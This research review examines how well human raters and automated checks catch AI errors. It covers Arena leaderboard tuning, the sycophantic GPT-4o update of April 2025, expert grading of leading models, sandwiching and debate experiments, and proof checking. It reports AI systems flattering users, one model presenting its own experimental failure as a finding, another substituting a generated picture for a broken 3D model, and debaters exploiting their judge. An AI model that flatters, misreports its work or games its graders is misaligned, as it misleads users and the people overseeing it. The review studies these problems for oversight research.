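Developers can also train on Arena's data. Singh and colleagues found that 61.4% of the data went to developers of proprietary models, partly because Arena showed models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta far more often than others. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 30% and then 70%, the model won more often on Arena-Hard-Auto, an automatic benchmark whose results closely track Arena's. They see this as a risk of overfitting, where a model improves more on the test than on the work the test is meant to measure. A higher win rate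 alone isn't enough to tell overfitting from real improvement, because it doesn't measure whether more of the answers were correct.

Withdrawing models can distort the ranking even without any tuning. Suppose model B beats A while most visitors ask for general advice, A is withdrawn, and C beats B after many visitors have switched to programming questions. The scores then place C above A, although A might win a direct comparison on either kind of question. Singh and colleagues found that Arena often stopped showing models without announcing it, and did so more often with open models than with proprietary ones. This leaves fewer direct comparisons to correct such errors.

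The best-known example of tuning came in April 2025, when Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on Arena. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customised model "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena changed its rules in response, and by September 2025 its *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) limited the ranking to generally available models.

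That rule prevents a developer from advertising one model and releasing another, but the developer can still tune the released model to win votes. The Llama episode is evidence that a large developer treated voters' approval as a target in its own right. It doesn't show whether the customised version gave more wrong answers, or more convincing ones.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, is a better documented case of user feedback going wrong. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

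OpenAI published two explanations within a week. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

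The formal models of sycophancy help explain how harmless-looking changes can combine in this way. Suppose sycophantic answers receive 0.2 points less total reward than frank ones, and each of three changes raises their reward by 0.1. With any one change, frank answers stay ahead and training still discourages sycophancy, but with all three, sycophantic answers lead by 0.1 points and training makes them more common.

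Before release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's automatic evaluations, and users seemed to like it in an A/B test. Such a test gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. These testers were experienced model designers who knew the company's written standards for model behaviour. None of them explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh these impressions against favourable measurements. It released the update because users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

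The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem. It relied on side-by-side preferences, usage and thumbs ratings, which the new reward also used. If users give a thumbs-up to agreeable answers during training, other users will probably do the same during the test.

User feedback also helped OpenAI discover the mistake. The company monitored early use and users' reactions for two days after the release, and by Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started the full withdrawal on Monday. Recognising flattery takes no special training, so lack of expertise only partly explains the earlier approval. A single supportive reply can seem kind, and the pattern of flattery becomes obvious only over many conversations.

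In its first account, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, much as Liang and colleagues had improved their shopping assistants by collecting ratings after the outcome. In its second, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and poor reliability as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good.

### User feedback and paid annotation

A developer can give paid annotators written criteria, test them on examples with known answers, dismiss careless ones and pay for more time. ChatGPT users, by contrast, choose whether to click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so their feedback comes disproportionately from people with strong reactions. They judge replies to their own problems, often while upset or hoping for a particular answer, and nobody has asked them to separate correctness from satisfaction. OpenAI still considers their clicks useful, since a thumbs-down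 usually means something went wrong.

The GPT-4o episode is therefore evidence about user feedback. It does not settle how strongly ordinary RLHF with paid raters encourages models to mislead, which is the question Chandna and colleagues raised. If OpenAI's main reward came largely from paid annotation, the episode would suggest that paid ratings had restrained sycophancy. OpenAI did not say what that reward consisted of, only that its rewards in general take account of correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers.

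### Benchmark leaders graded by experts

Experts can disagree with automatic tests as well as with lay raters. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives models tasks from its own work and has staff grade the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard the group expects of its employees. Even the two models at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, fell short.

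For each task, the graders use a list of requirements that a human employee's work would have to meet, and the score is the share the model meets. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best two models in an earlier round, in October, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, averaged 65%. They stress that this is still a failure, because the group would reject or revise such work from an employee. The models may also have met mainly the easier requirements.

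In that round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but gave them too little room to write their answers, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A hurried reader could easily have accepted this false finding, because spotting the error required checking the setup. Other failures were matters of judgment and presentation. For example, Fable 5.1 crammed too much information into a chart, while Epoch's own designer had produced a simple one.

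According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, GPT-6 Astra tied for first on the index and Fable 5.1 ranked lower, but the graders gave both 65%. That round had only 11 tasks. If the difference between two models' grades typically varies by 20 points from task to task, an average over 11 tasks has a margin of error of about 13 points. The equal grades don't show that the two models are equally good at this work.

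Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, so the average leaves out work that models already do well. Epoch's staff also apply their own group's standards, and another employer might grade the same work differently.

Neither the index nor the grading involves lay raters, so these results can't show that anyone found the models' work more convincing than it deserved. They do affect how to read studies that use automatic tests as the gold label, because a program can pass every test and still be hard to maintain, and a model can lead on benchmarks but fall short at open-ended work. If training on ratings harms qualities that the tests don't cover, a study based on those tests won't detect it.

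In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator thezvi suggests that GPT-6.2 Astra is good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user intended. This could help explain why the model's work fell short of Epoch's standard, but it is an impression from using the model, not a test of how OpenAI trained it.

For *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a Center for AI Safety study of AI agents on freelance projects, researchers built an AI judge that opened the files and inspected them as a client would. They concluded that human judges were still necessary.

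In one of these projects, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator. The picture was supposed to show its 3D model, which was misshapen and had no surface textures. A client who looked only at the picture might have approved the work, but one with the software to open the 3D file would have seen the problem at once. It is unknown whether training on ratings contributed to the substitution.

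### Isolating the effect of feedback

The version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT scored 18 points lower in Arena's expert ranking than in its general one. Training on users' reactions may have contributed by favouring charm over substance, but the model's age and lack of extended reasoning could explain the difference just as well. GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, also did worse on expert prompts, while OpenAI's newer reasoning models did better.

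OpenAI's A/B test avoided some of this confusion by comparing users of the new version with users of the old one, so OpenAI could attribute a difference in their reactions to the update as a whole. The test couldn't show which part of the update was responsible, or whether the answers had become better.

OpenAI also tests many changes separately before combining them. Even with a measure of sycophancy, these separate tests could have missed a problem that appeared only when the changes were combined. A more informative experiment would start from the full update, remove only the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and train again. Experts would judge both versions' answers to the same prompts without knowing which was which, and users would rate them separately. If the version trained with the reward earned higher user ratings but no better expert verdicts, the reward would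 be the likely cause. Only OpenAI has the data and model needed to run this experiment, and neither of its accounts describes one like it.

Public incidents are also an unrepresentative sample of what goes wrong, so they are weak evidence of how common less visible errors are. OpenAI withdrew its update within days because the change was easy to notice. If training had taught the model to make subtle errors about medicine or law, users might have kept approving them, and the company would have had less reason to investigate.

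## Experiments that help non-experts judge better

Developers cannot pay experts to check every output, so researchers have tried giving non-expert raters help, usually from another AI model. The help may be a chat with the model, a set of sources or an argument between two models. It can bring raters closer to expert verdicts, but it can also lead them to adopt the assisting model's mistakes. An experiment therefore needs to compare assisted raters both with experts and with a person who accepts every answer that model gives.

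### Sandwiching and the share of the gap closed

Ajeya Cotra proposed the standard design for such experiments, called sandwiching, in 2021. It uses a model that is better at some task than one group of people and worse than another.

The non-experts lack some knowledge or skill the task requires and try to get good work out of the model. They may question it, retrain it or compare its answers, but they may not use anything the experts have said or written. The model has most of the missing knowledge but doesn't apply it reliably. Only at the end do the experts take part, by judging how well the non-experts did. In one of Cotra's examples, people without medical training would try to make a model give only sound medical advice, without asking a clinician or opening a medical textbook.

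The non-experts stand in for people supervising a model that nobody can fully check. Here, though, experts can reveal the non-experts' mistakes afterwards, so researchers can improve the method for helping them judge and try again. The researchers want a method that would work the first time, with no expert to correct it.

The result is easiest to read as the share of the gap that help closes:

share closed = (aided accuracy − unaided accuracy) / (expert accuracy − unaided accuracy)

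Suppose non-experts are right 60% of the time alone and 75% with help, while experts are right 90% of the time. Help has closed 15 of the 30 points, or half the gap. But if the model is right 80% of the time by itself, the raters would have done better to accept all its answers, which would have closed two thirds of the gap.

### The first test

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, by Samuel Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic, describes the first test. It used MMLU exam questions, on subjects participants knew too little about, and QuALITY questions, with a five-minute limit that left them too little time. On each task, five people answered 100 questions with a chatbot's help and another 100 without it. They could question the chatbot freely and restart the conversation to see whether it would contradict itself.

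| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People without help | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model's help | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts or untimed readers (estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |
| Share of the gap closed by help | 55% | 63% |
| Share closed by accepting the model's best answers | 26% | 41% |

People with help clearly outperformed the model even when it used its best method, in which it reasoned step by step 20 times and the researchers kept the reasoning that a reward model scored highest.

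The sample was tiny, however, with only four people per task. The researchers had left out the top scorer on each task because these two people scored 84% and 89% without help and hardly counted as non-experts. Participants also learned the correct answer after each question, which people supervising a very advanced model could not. This probably taught them little, since their accuracy improved by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves.

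Help also raised participants' average confidence on MMLU from 54% to 80%. On 84 questions, the group's combined answer had the highest possible confidence, 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right.

### Did participants question the model or defer to it?

Participants reported that cross-examining the chatbot had helped them. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, obtained the original data and found that participants had sent more messages when they answered incorrectly, which does not fit this account well. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 5.6 messages when they answered incorrectly and 4.5 when they answered correctly. In a second dataset from the same researchers, the averages were 5.8 and 3.6. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

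Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, so the pattern doesn't prove that cross-examination was useless. But a rough calculation shows that deferring to the chatbot could explain the result. A person who knew 43% of the answers and guessed among four options on the rest would score 57%, as the participants did without help. If that person instead copied the chatbot's direct answers to the unknown questions, and 57% of those were right, the score would rise to 76%, close to the participants' assisted score of 75%. The calculation assumes that people can tell which answers they know and that the chatbot does no worse on the questions they find hard.

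On QuALITY, Recchia and colleagues found no link between conversation length and accuracy. The same calculation gives 72% for this task, about five points below the real score. Participants could ask the chatbot for a quotation and look it up in the story, so some probably were checking its answers.

Having people answer what they know and defer on the rest works only while they know things the model doesn't. That advantage shrinks as models learn more.

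### Harder questions and time for research

For their two studies, Recchia and colleagues chose questions on medicine, contract law, the law of evidence and Lojban, an invented language, so that few participants could rely on what they already knew. Each question had two options. Participants knew that the AI model was usually but not always right.

In the first study, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each, first alone and then after chatting with the model. The model answered three of the four correctly. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting every answer the model gave. Chatting with the model closed 36% of the gap between their initial accuracy and a perfect score, while accepting all its answers would have closed 44%.

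Each participant faced one question that the model had got wrong. They reached the right answer in 72 of these 192 cases, or 38%, which is worse than tossing a coin. In 20 of the 72, the model had switched to the right answer during the chat. In 40, the participant had noticed the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. Looking for contradictions would not work against a model whose wrong answers are consistent with each other.

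Half of the participants had read the model's arguments for both options before the chat. They did not do significantly better overall than the other half (73% compared with 69%), but they did better on the questions the model got wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this last analysis, so the finding needs to be replicated.

The second study gave people internet access and much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers worked on 48 questions each. For every question, they stated how likely each option was to be correct, read GPT-4's answer and its argument, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI. Half of them also received a list of points to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

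GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. The freelancers were right on 73% with the list and 74% without it. A separate group of ten people, who had web search but never saw GPT-4's answers, also averaged 73%. The list may have failed partly because it was poor. Experts thought only about 40% of its suggestions were likely to help.

After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. This also happened in a later group that earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues think participants became more confident whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims. An argument for a wrong answer can contain five true statements and one false one, and a reader who confirms the five may then trust the conclusion. The researchers add that raters could show the same bias without seeing the model's answer if they can guess it.

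### Evidence without a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) studied a task closer to real rating work. People judged whether single sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. They could search the web but had no special skill in fact-checking and spent only a few minutes on each sentence. More reliable human raters supplied the gold labels.

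The researchers also built an AI fact-checker that split a sentence into claims, searched for evidence, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. It repeated this process 50 times per sentence. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of usable runs that gave that verdict.

Across all 1,918 sentences, the fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and a majority vote of human raters 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the fact-checker was right only 60.5% of the time and the majority vote 71.3%. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain was only 1.6 points because the majority vote's roughly 11-point advantage applied to just 15% of the sentences. It may also be slightly overstated, since the researchers picked the 62% threshold from those that worked best on the same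 sentences.

Different groups of raters then received different parts of the fact-checker's work. On the 280 uncertain sentences, individual raters were right 69.3% of the time without help and 73.3% when they saw search results and selected quotations. No other kind of help raised accuracy significantly.

Splitting the sentences by whether the fact-checker's verdict was right shows why. Raters who saw only quotations did better than unaided raters when the verdict was right (79% compared with 71%) and no worse when it was wrong (64% compared with 62%). Raters who also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict reached about 85% when the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. A verdict with a confidence score also misled raters. Arguments for both verdicts had no clear effect in either case, possibly because raters ignored them.

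Jain and colleagues call the harmful effect over-reliance. *Show me the evidence* (2026), another study of fact-checking, gives a broader and more common definition that includes any acceptance of incorrect AI output. By that definition, a rater who accepts a wrong verdict over-relies even if they would have made the same mistake alone. Comparing raters with an unaided group, as Jain and colleagues did, isolates the mistakes the help caused.

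*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar imbalance on 122 questions where a model had low confidence. One form of help raised people's accuracy by 17 points on questions the model got right and by 5 points on questions it got wrong, and the 5-point gain was not statistically significant. When the model was wrong, people who saw its output adopted its answer more than half the time.

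When several raters with quotations voted on each of DeepMind's uncertain sentences, they were right 84.5% of the time, which raised accuracy over the whole set to 91.3%. Practice may explain part of this improvement, because the unaided votes came from an earlier round. By a still later round, individual raters' unaided accuracy on the whole set had risen from 75% to 83%. Quotations no longer helped them, and showing them everything, including the verdict and confidence, made them less accurate.

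### Source passages compared with explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested a related choice with 162 people, who checked answers that an AI model had supposedly extracted from news articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the whole article, another saw the three passages that best matched the answer's wording, and a third saw an AI model's explanation of the answer. The last row of the table can be worked out from the other rows.

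| | Whole article | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Approval rate | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| False positive rate (calculated) | about 26% | about 19% | about 60% |

People who read the explanations approved roughly three times as many wrong answers as people who read the passages. They offset these errors by rejecting almost no right answers, which were more than twice as common as wrong ones. The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, and someone who looked only at accuracy and speed might prefer the explanations.

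Explanations looked worse in this experiment than they would have if the model had checked the answers honestly. The researchers told the model to justify every answer, right or wrong, but told participants that a different AI would check each answer and say whether it was correct. The result applies best to a model defending its own output, as chatbots usually do when users ask them to explain an answer. Short passages also have a weakness. People with the whole article were the most accurate on answers that summarised or combined several facts, although their lead over the passages group was not significant.

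### Debate and critique

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to help people judge AI answers. Two equally capable models argue for different answers, and a person decides who is right. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to refute. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the mixed results since then. In early experiments, short debates about QuALITY stories did not make judges more accurate. But in 2023, debate beat advice from a single expert when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not.

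Critique is a simpler method, in which a model points out flaws in an output before a person judges it. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) sums up the results of CriticGPT, a model OpenAI built in 2024 to find bugs in code. People did better with CriticGPT than without it, but no better than CriticGPT alone.

Carro and colleagues ran a debate experiment as part of a study with 507 people. Participants chose between two statements about a technology that few people know well, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another group, a single adviser argued for one of the statements, which was wrong about half the time, and accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

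The debate group ended 9 points ahead, but with fewer than 100 people in each group, the margin of error on that difference is about 15 points. The debate group also started unusually low, so chance may explain some of its rise. Participants would have done far better by copying any of five commercial models, which answered 85–93% of the same questions correctly before reading any debate, than by judging the debate themselves. These questions therefore don't represent the cases debate is meant for, where nobody can safely trust a model's answer.

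Researchers have since used debate to train models as well as to advise people. According to Carro and colleagues, one 2026 experiment improved a model's mathematics by training it in debates judged by a weaker model, though the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Another gave the first evidence that training through debate produces less reward hacking than ordinary AI feedback. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) similarly uses a critic's arguments to help a weak judge assign rewards to proposed answers. It also cites a 2025 comparison of four kinds of oversight in which debate did best, but all four succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

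### Helping people say what they want

Some methods help non-experts before the model does the work. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) applied sandwiching to people who want a website but can't write a professional specification. The system divides the job into small decisions and asks the user to choose or rank options, or to reply that they don't know or don't care. It then writes the specification, and an AI judge counts how many of the user's intended requirements the specification meets.

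The largest reported gain is 54%, from 0.36 to 0.55 of the requirements with Gemini 2.5 Pro. But that compares the system with free conversation, which did worse than no conversation (0.46). Compared with no conversation, the gain is 19%. Another AI model played the users in nearly all of these tests. Only one real non-expert took part, on ten cases, and the score also rose as that person answered more questions.

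Zhou and colleagues also trained the system to ask fewer questions that simulated users didn't care about, which slightly raised the share of requirements met, from 0.527 to 0.536. This is a rare case of non-expert feedback improving a result that the users could not have specified themselves. But the score measures whether a specification fits the user's wishes, and the user is the authority on those. It is therefore weak evidence of whether help enables people to notice factual errors.

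### When a rater adds to the model's own judgment

A simple condition determines whether a rater does better than accepting every answer. Suppose a model is right with probability *m*. The rater catches a share *c* of its wrong answers and rejects a share *u* of its right ones. When there are only two options, the rater gains (1 − m)c and loses mu compared with accepting everything, so judging is worthwhile only if

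c / u > m / (1 − m)

In Recchia and colleagues' first study, the model was right 75% of the time. To be more accurate than if they had accepted every answer, participants had to reject wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which they rejected right ones. They rejected 38% of the wrong answers and about 18% of the right ones, a ratio of only 2.1. DeepMind's raters who saw quotations had a ratio of 3.1 on the uncertain sentences, where they needed only 1.5. They would have needed 7 on the whole set, where the fact-checker was right far more often. For a model that is right 95% of the time, the ratio must exceed 19.

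Beating this test is not enough if developers use the ratings for training. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, the people who read explanations beat it easily because they rejected only about 2% of right answers. But they also approved about 60% of wrong ones, so training a model on their judgments would do little to discourage those errors.

Help can also make raters' errors more alike, and adding raters would not cancel out mistakes they all took from one assistant. In Recchia and colleagues' second study, the scores of people who saw GPT-4's answers typically varied by 4 to 6 points, compared with 12 among the ten who worked without them. Two of those ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 aided participants, and two others scored below 60%. Ten people are too few to establish the difference, but we would expect it if most aided participants followed the same model.

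On this evidence, help narrows the gap when it gives raters something to compare with the answer, such as a story, a quotation or a passage. When raters instead get a conclusion and reasons to believe it, much of the apparent improvement comes from trusting the assistant, and they become less able to notice when the assistant is wrong.

Sending people only the items a model is unsure about avoids part of this problem, but it leaves confident mistakes unexamined. In DeepMind's best arrangement, about 170 of the 1,918 sentences still had the wrong label. The fact-checker had been confident about roughly 125 of those, so no person reviewed them.

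## Measuring the gap when experts cannot judge directly

Every measure of the rater–expert gap compares ratings with a verdict that researchers trust. On the hardest tasks there may be no such verdict, because experts need months to reach one, disagree with each other or all make the same mistake. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) describes a biology video whose narrator places DNA replication in the wrong phase of the cell cycle. Twelve people with teaching experience accepted the explanation as essentially correct, although one admitted not knowing enough to judge it. An AI system for scoring videos detected the mistake. If researchers had used the teachers' verdict as the gold label, they would have counted a rater who accepted the explanation as right and measured no gap.

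Researchers have several substitutes for a direct expert verdict, and each can mislead in its own way.

### Planted errors

When researchers plant an error in an AI output, they know the correct verdict without asking experts. Dong and colleagues used this method to test whether the same twelve people would notice mistakes by their AI system, EduPanel. It scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as accuracy and pacing. The participants first scored twelve videos alone, then saw EduPanel's scores and reasons and stated how far they agreed. The researchers had secretly changed some of EduPanel's scores by at least two points, and the analysis included 26 of these changes.

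Participants disagreed with 44% of the altered scores and with 10% of the sound ones. They caught 29% of the two-point changes and 55% of the four-point changes. Participants who missed an altered score did not usually adopt it. They revised only 21% of their own scores on these items, and about one in six of those revisions moved towards the false score.

These two rates can also be used to estimate how many errors an evaluator's ordinary output contains. If people object to a share *f* of the output and a share *e* of it is wrong, then

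f = 0.44e + 0.10(1 − e)

If raters object to 20% of the output, about 29% of it is wrong, assuming they catch natural errors as easily as planted ones. If they catch only 22% of natural errors, the same 20% objection rate would mean that 83% of the output is wrong.

Natural errors may well be harder to catch than planted ones. Dong and colleagues excluded altered scores if the participants' own scores showed no clear consensus, or if spotting the change required knowledge from outside the video. That rule would exclude mistakes like the one about DNA. Training also hasn't selected planted errors, like those in Wu and Aji's study, for getting past raters. If raters catch the same share of planted errors before and after a model's training, they have stayed equally alert, but the model's own errors may still have become more convincing. A better test would plant errors that the trained model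 made and an exact check exposed.

### Exact and approximate checks

An exact check gives a verdict without relying on anyone's impression of the output. A computer can multiply two proposed factors to see whether they give the right number, or check every step of a formal proof. Many automatic checks are less exact. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) studies AI models that judge from screenshots whether an AI agent has completed a task on the web. Two earlier systems of this kind had false positive rates of at least 45% and 22%. The researchers' own system reduced the rate to between 1% and 8%, but this was measured against human labels, so any mistake the system shared with the labellers would not count as an error.

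Rosset and colleagues also score how well an agent worked separately from whether the user got what they wanted. An agent that does everything right until a login page blocks it gets full marks for process and none for outcome. If raters judge the process and the check covers only the outcome, the study will show a gap even though nobody has made a mistake.

### What a proof checker settles

Mathematics in late 2026 is the clearest example of exact checks replacing expert verdicts. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model, and published it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the proof is too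 long for any human to check. Instead, a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms. The day after the release, the communities behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct.

A valid proof can still prove the wrong thing if the code states a weaker theorem or assumes something equivalent to the conclusion. According to menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann*, the communities therefore checked the proof, the wording of the problem, and whether the proved theorem matched that wording. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) adds that the theorem was identical to Mathlib's existing definition of the hypothesis and that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms.

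The checker itself could also contain errors. The communities ran several separately written checkers, since the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof.

People still had to judge whether Mathlib's definition expresses what Riemann meant. This is a far smaller task than reading 17 million lines, and mathematicians had written the definition before anyone had a proof to defend. In other cases the statement is contested. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid motion. The proof passed Lean and other checkers, but Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* reports that mathematicians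 were debating whether it answered the original question. A study that used "passes Lean" as its gold label would count this proof as correct, but an expert who thinks it proves a different theorem might reject it without finding a faulty step.

Lean also doesn't show whether a result matters or whether anyone can learn from it. Alpöge acknowledged that he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics around his own proof. If raters and experts disagree about how clear or important a proof is, checking it in Lean won't show which of them is right.

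### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. About 45% of the manuscripts came with computer-checkable proof code, as did about 42% of the main results, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Readers depended on expert review for the rest.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. The company also revised fourteen others, with changes that ranged from repairing proofs to updating a citation.

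Three of the 722 manuscripts (0.4%) had been withdrawn, but expert review had barely begun. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects some of the unverified proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts close to his field. He considered only seven relevant, and just one had a formal check.

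The checked manuscripts are also a poor guide to the unchecked ones. A false result can't pass Lean if its statement is formalized correctly, so errors are concentrated in the manuscripts without Lean code. If 5% of all 722 manuscripts were wrong, and all the errors were in the roughly 400 without code, about 36 of those 400, or 9%, would be wrong.

The manuscripts also don't show how often the model is right. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. To measure the gap between raters and experts, researchers would also need the failed attempts, including any that looked convincing.

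### Verdicts that arrive later

Some outputs can be judged reliably only after people have used them, tried to replicate them or built on them. Researchers can record ratings now and compare them with the outcome later, much as Liang and colleagues compared customers' ratings before and after the customers learned whether a purchase was suitable. This method can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, but it may be slow. For example, the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

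Ratings can have consequences long before experts reach a verdict. A paper published in May 2025 claimed that ChatGPT greatly improves students' learning. Other authors had cited it hundreds of times before its publisher retracted it over unreliable findings, according to Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*. Even a retraction is an incomplete verdict, because it withdraws the evidence without showing that the conclusion is false.

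A more serious problem is that convincing errors take longer to discover. Suppose a model gives 20 wrong answers in 100, and users discover half of them within a year. Training on ratings then makes the wrong answers more convincing but no rarer, so users discover only a quarter in the same time. The number of known errors falls from ten to five, and the model seems twice as reliable.

Researchers can choose a random sample of outputs in advance and investigate every one, whether or not anyone has complained. They should count cases without a verdict as unresolved, not as correct.

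### Experts who can each rule out one answer

Some questions are too broad for any single expert. A cardiologist may be able to rule out heart disease without knowing what illness the patient has. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from such partial verdicts.

Each question has K possible answers, exactly one of them correct, and each answer has its own specialist. The researchers pick a specialist at random and ask only whether that specialist's answer is correct. If the specialist says yes, the question has an ordinary gold label. If the specialist says no, the researchers record whether the model avoided that answer.

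A correct model answer always avoids it. A wrong one avoids it with probability (K − 2)/(K − 1), because the specialist is equally likely to rule out any of the K − 1 wrong answers. If *q* is the share of model answers that avoid the ruled-out option, it follows that

accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options and a *q* of 90%, the model's accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%, although nobody has identified the right answer to any of these questions.

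The same formula can give a false positive rate. Suppose raters approve 800 of this model's answers to 1,000 such questions, and 93% of the approved answers avoid the ruled-out option. Then about 79% of the approved answers are correct, which leaves 168 wrong. The model gave 300 wrong answers in all, so the raters' false positive rate is 56%.

The price is that each partial verdict carries less information than a full one. To be as precise as *n* gold labels, an estimate needs

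n × (1 + (K − 2)/accuracy)

partial verdicts. That is about 3.9 times as many for four options and an accuracy of 70%, but 71 times as many for 16 options and an accuracy of 20%. Yin and colleagues ran into this problem when a model had to sort 496 Japanese financial reports into 16 industries. Partial verdicts put its accuracy at 11%, with a typical error of 16 points, while gold labels put it at 19%.

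Specialists' mistakes also have a magnified effect on the estimate. If 5% of the "no" verdicts rule out the right answer, and these mistakes are unrelated to the model's, a model with 70% accuracy will be estimated at 61%. If the model is wrong on all of those questions, the estimate will be 75%, because the model gets credit for avoiding an answer that was correct. Yin and colleagues could not observe such mistakes, since they generated the specialists' verdicts from known answers. The method also requires a fixed list of options, so it doesn't apply directly to an essay or a business plan.

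### Disagreement among models

When AI models give different answers to a question, at least one may be wrong, or the question may have no single right answer. Either way, their disagreement can direct scarce expert time to the hard cases.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 models classify political texts, for example by whether a passage concerned fiscal policy. For two of the tasks, they gave five political scientists who specialised in the subjects the ten texts on which the models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least. The specialists agreed with each other 93% of the time on the first kind of text and 60% on the second, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Agreement among crowd workers did not fall similarly, but it was low on both kinds, at 60% and 66%.

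The sample was small, and low agreement doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake. On another task, clearer instructions raised agreement among three human coders from 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Much of their earlier disagreement therefore came from unclear instructions.

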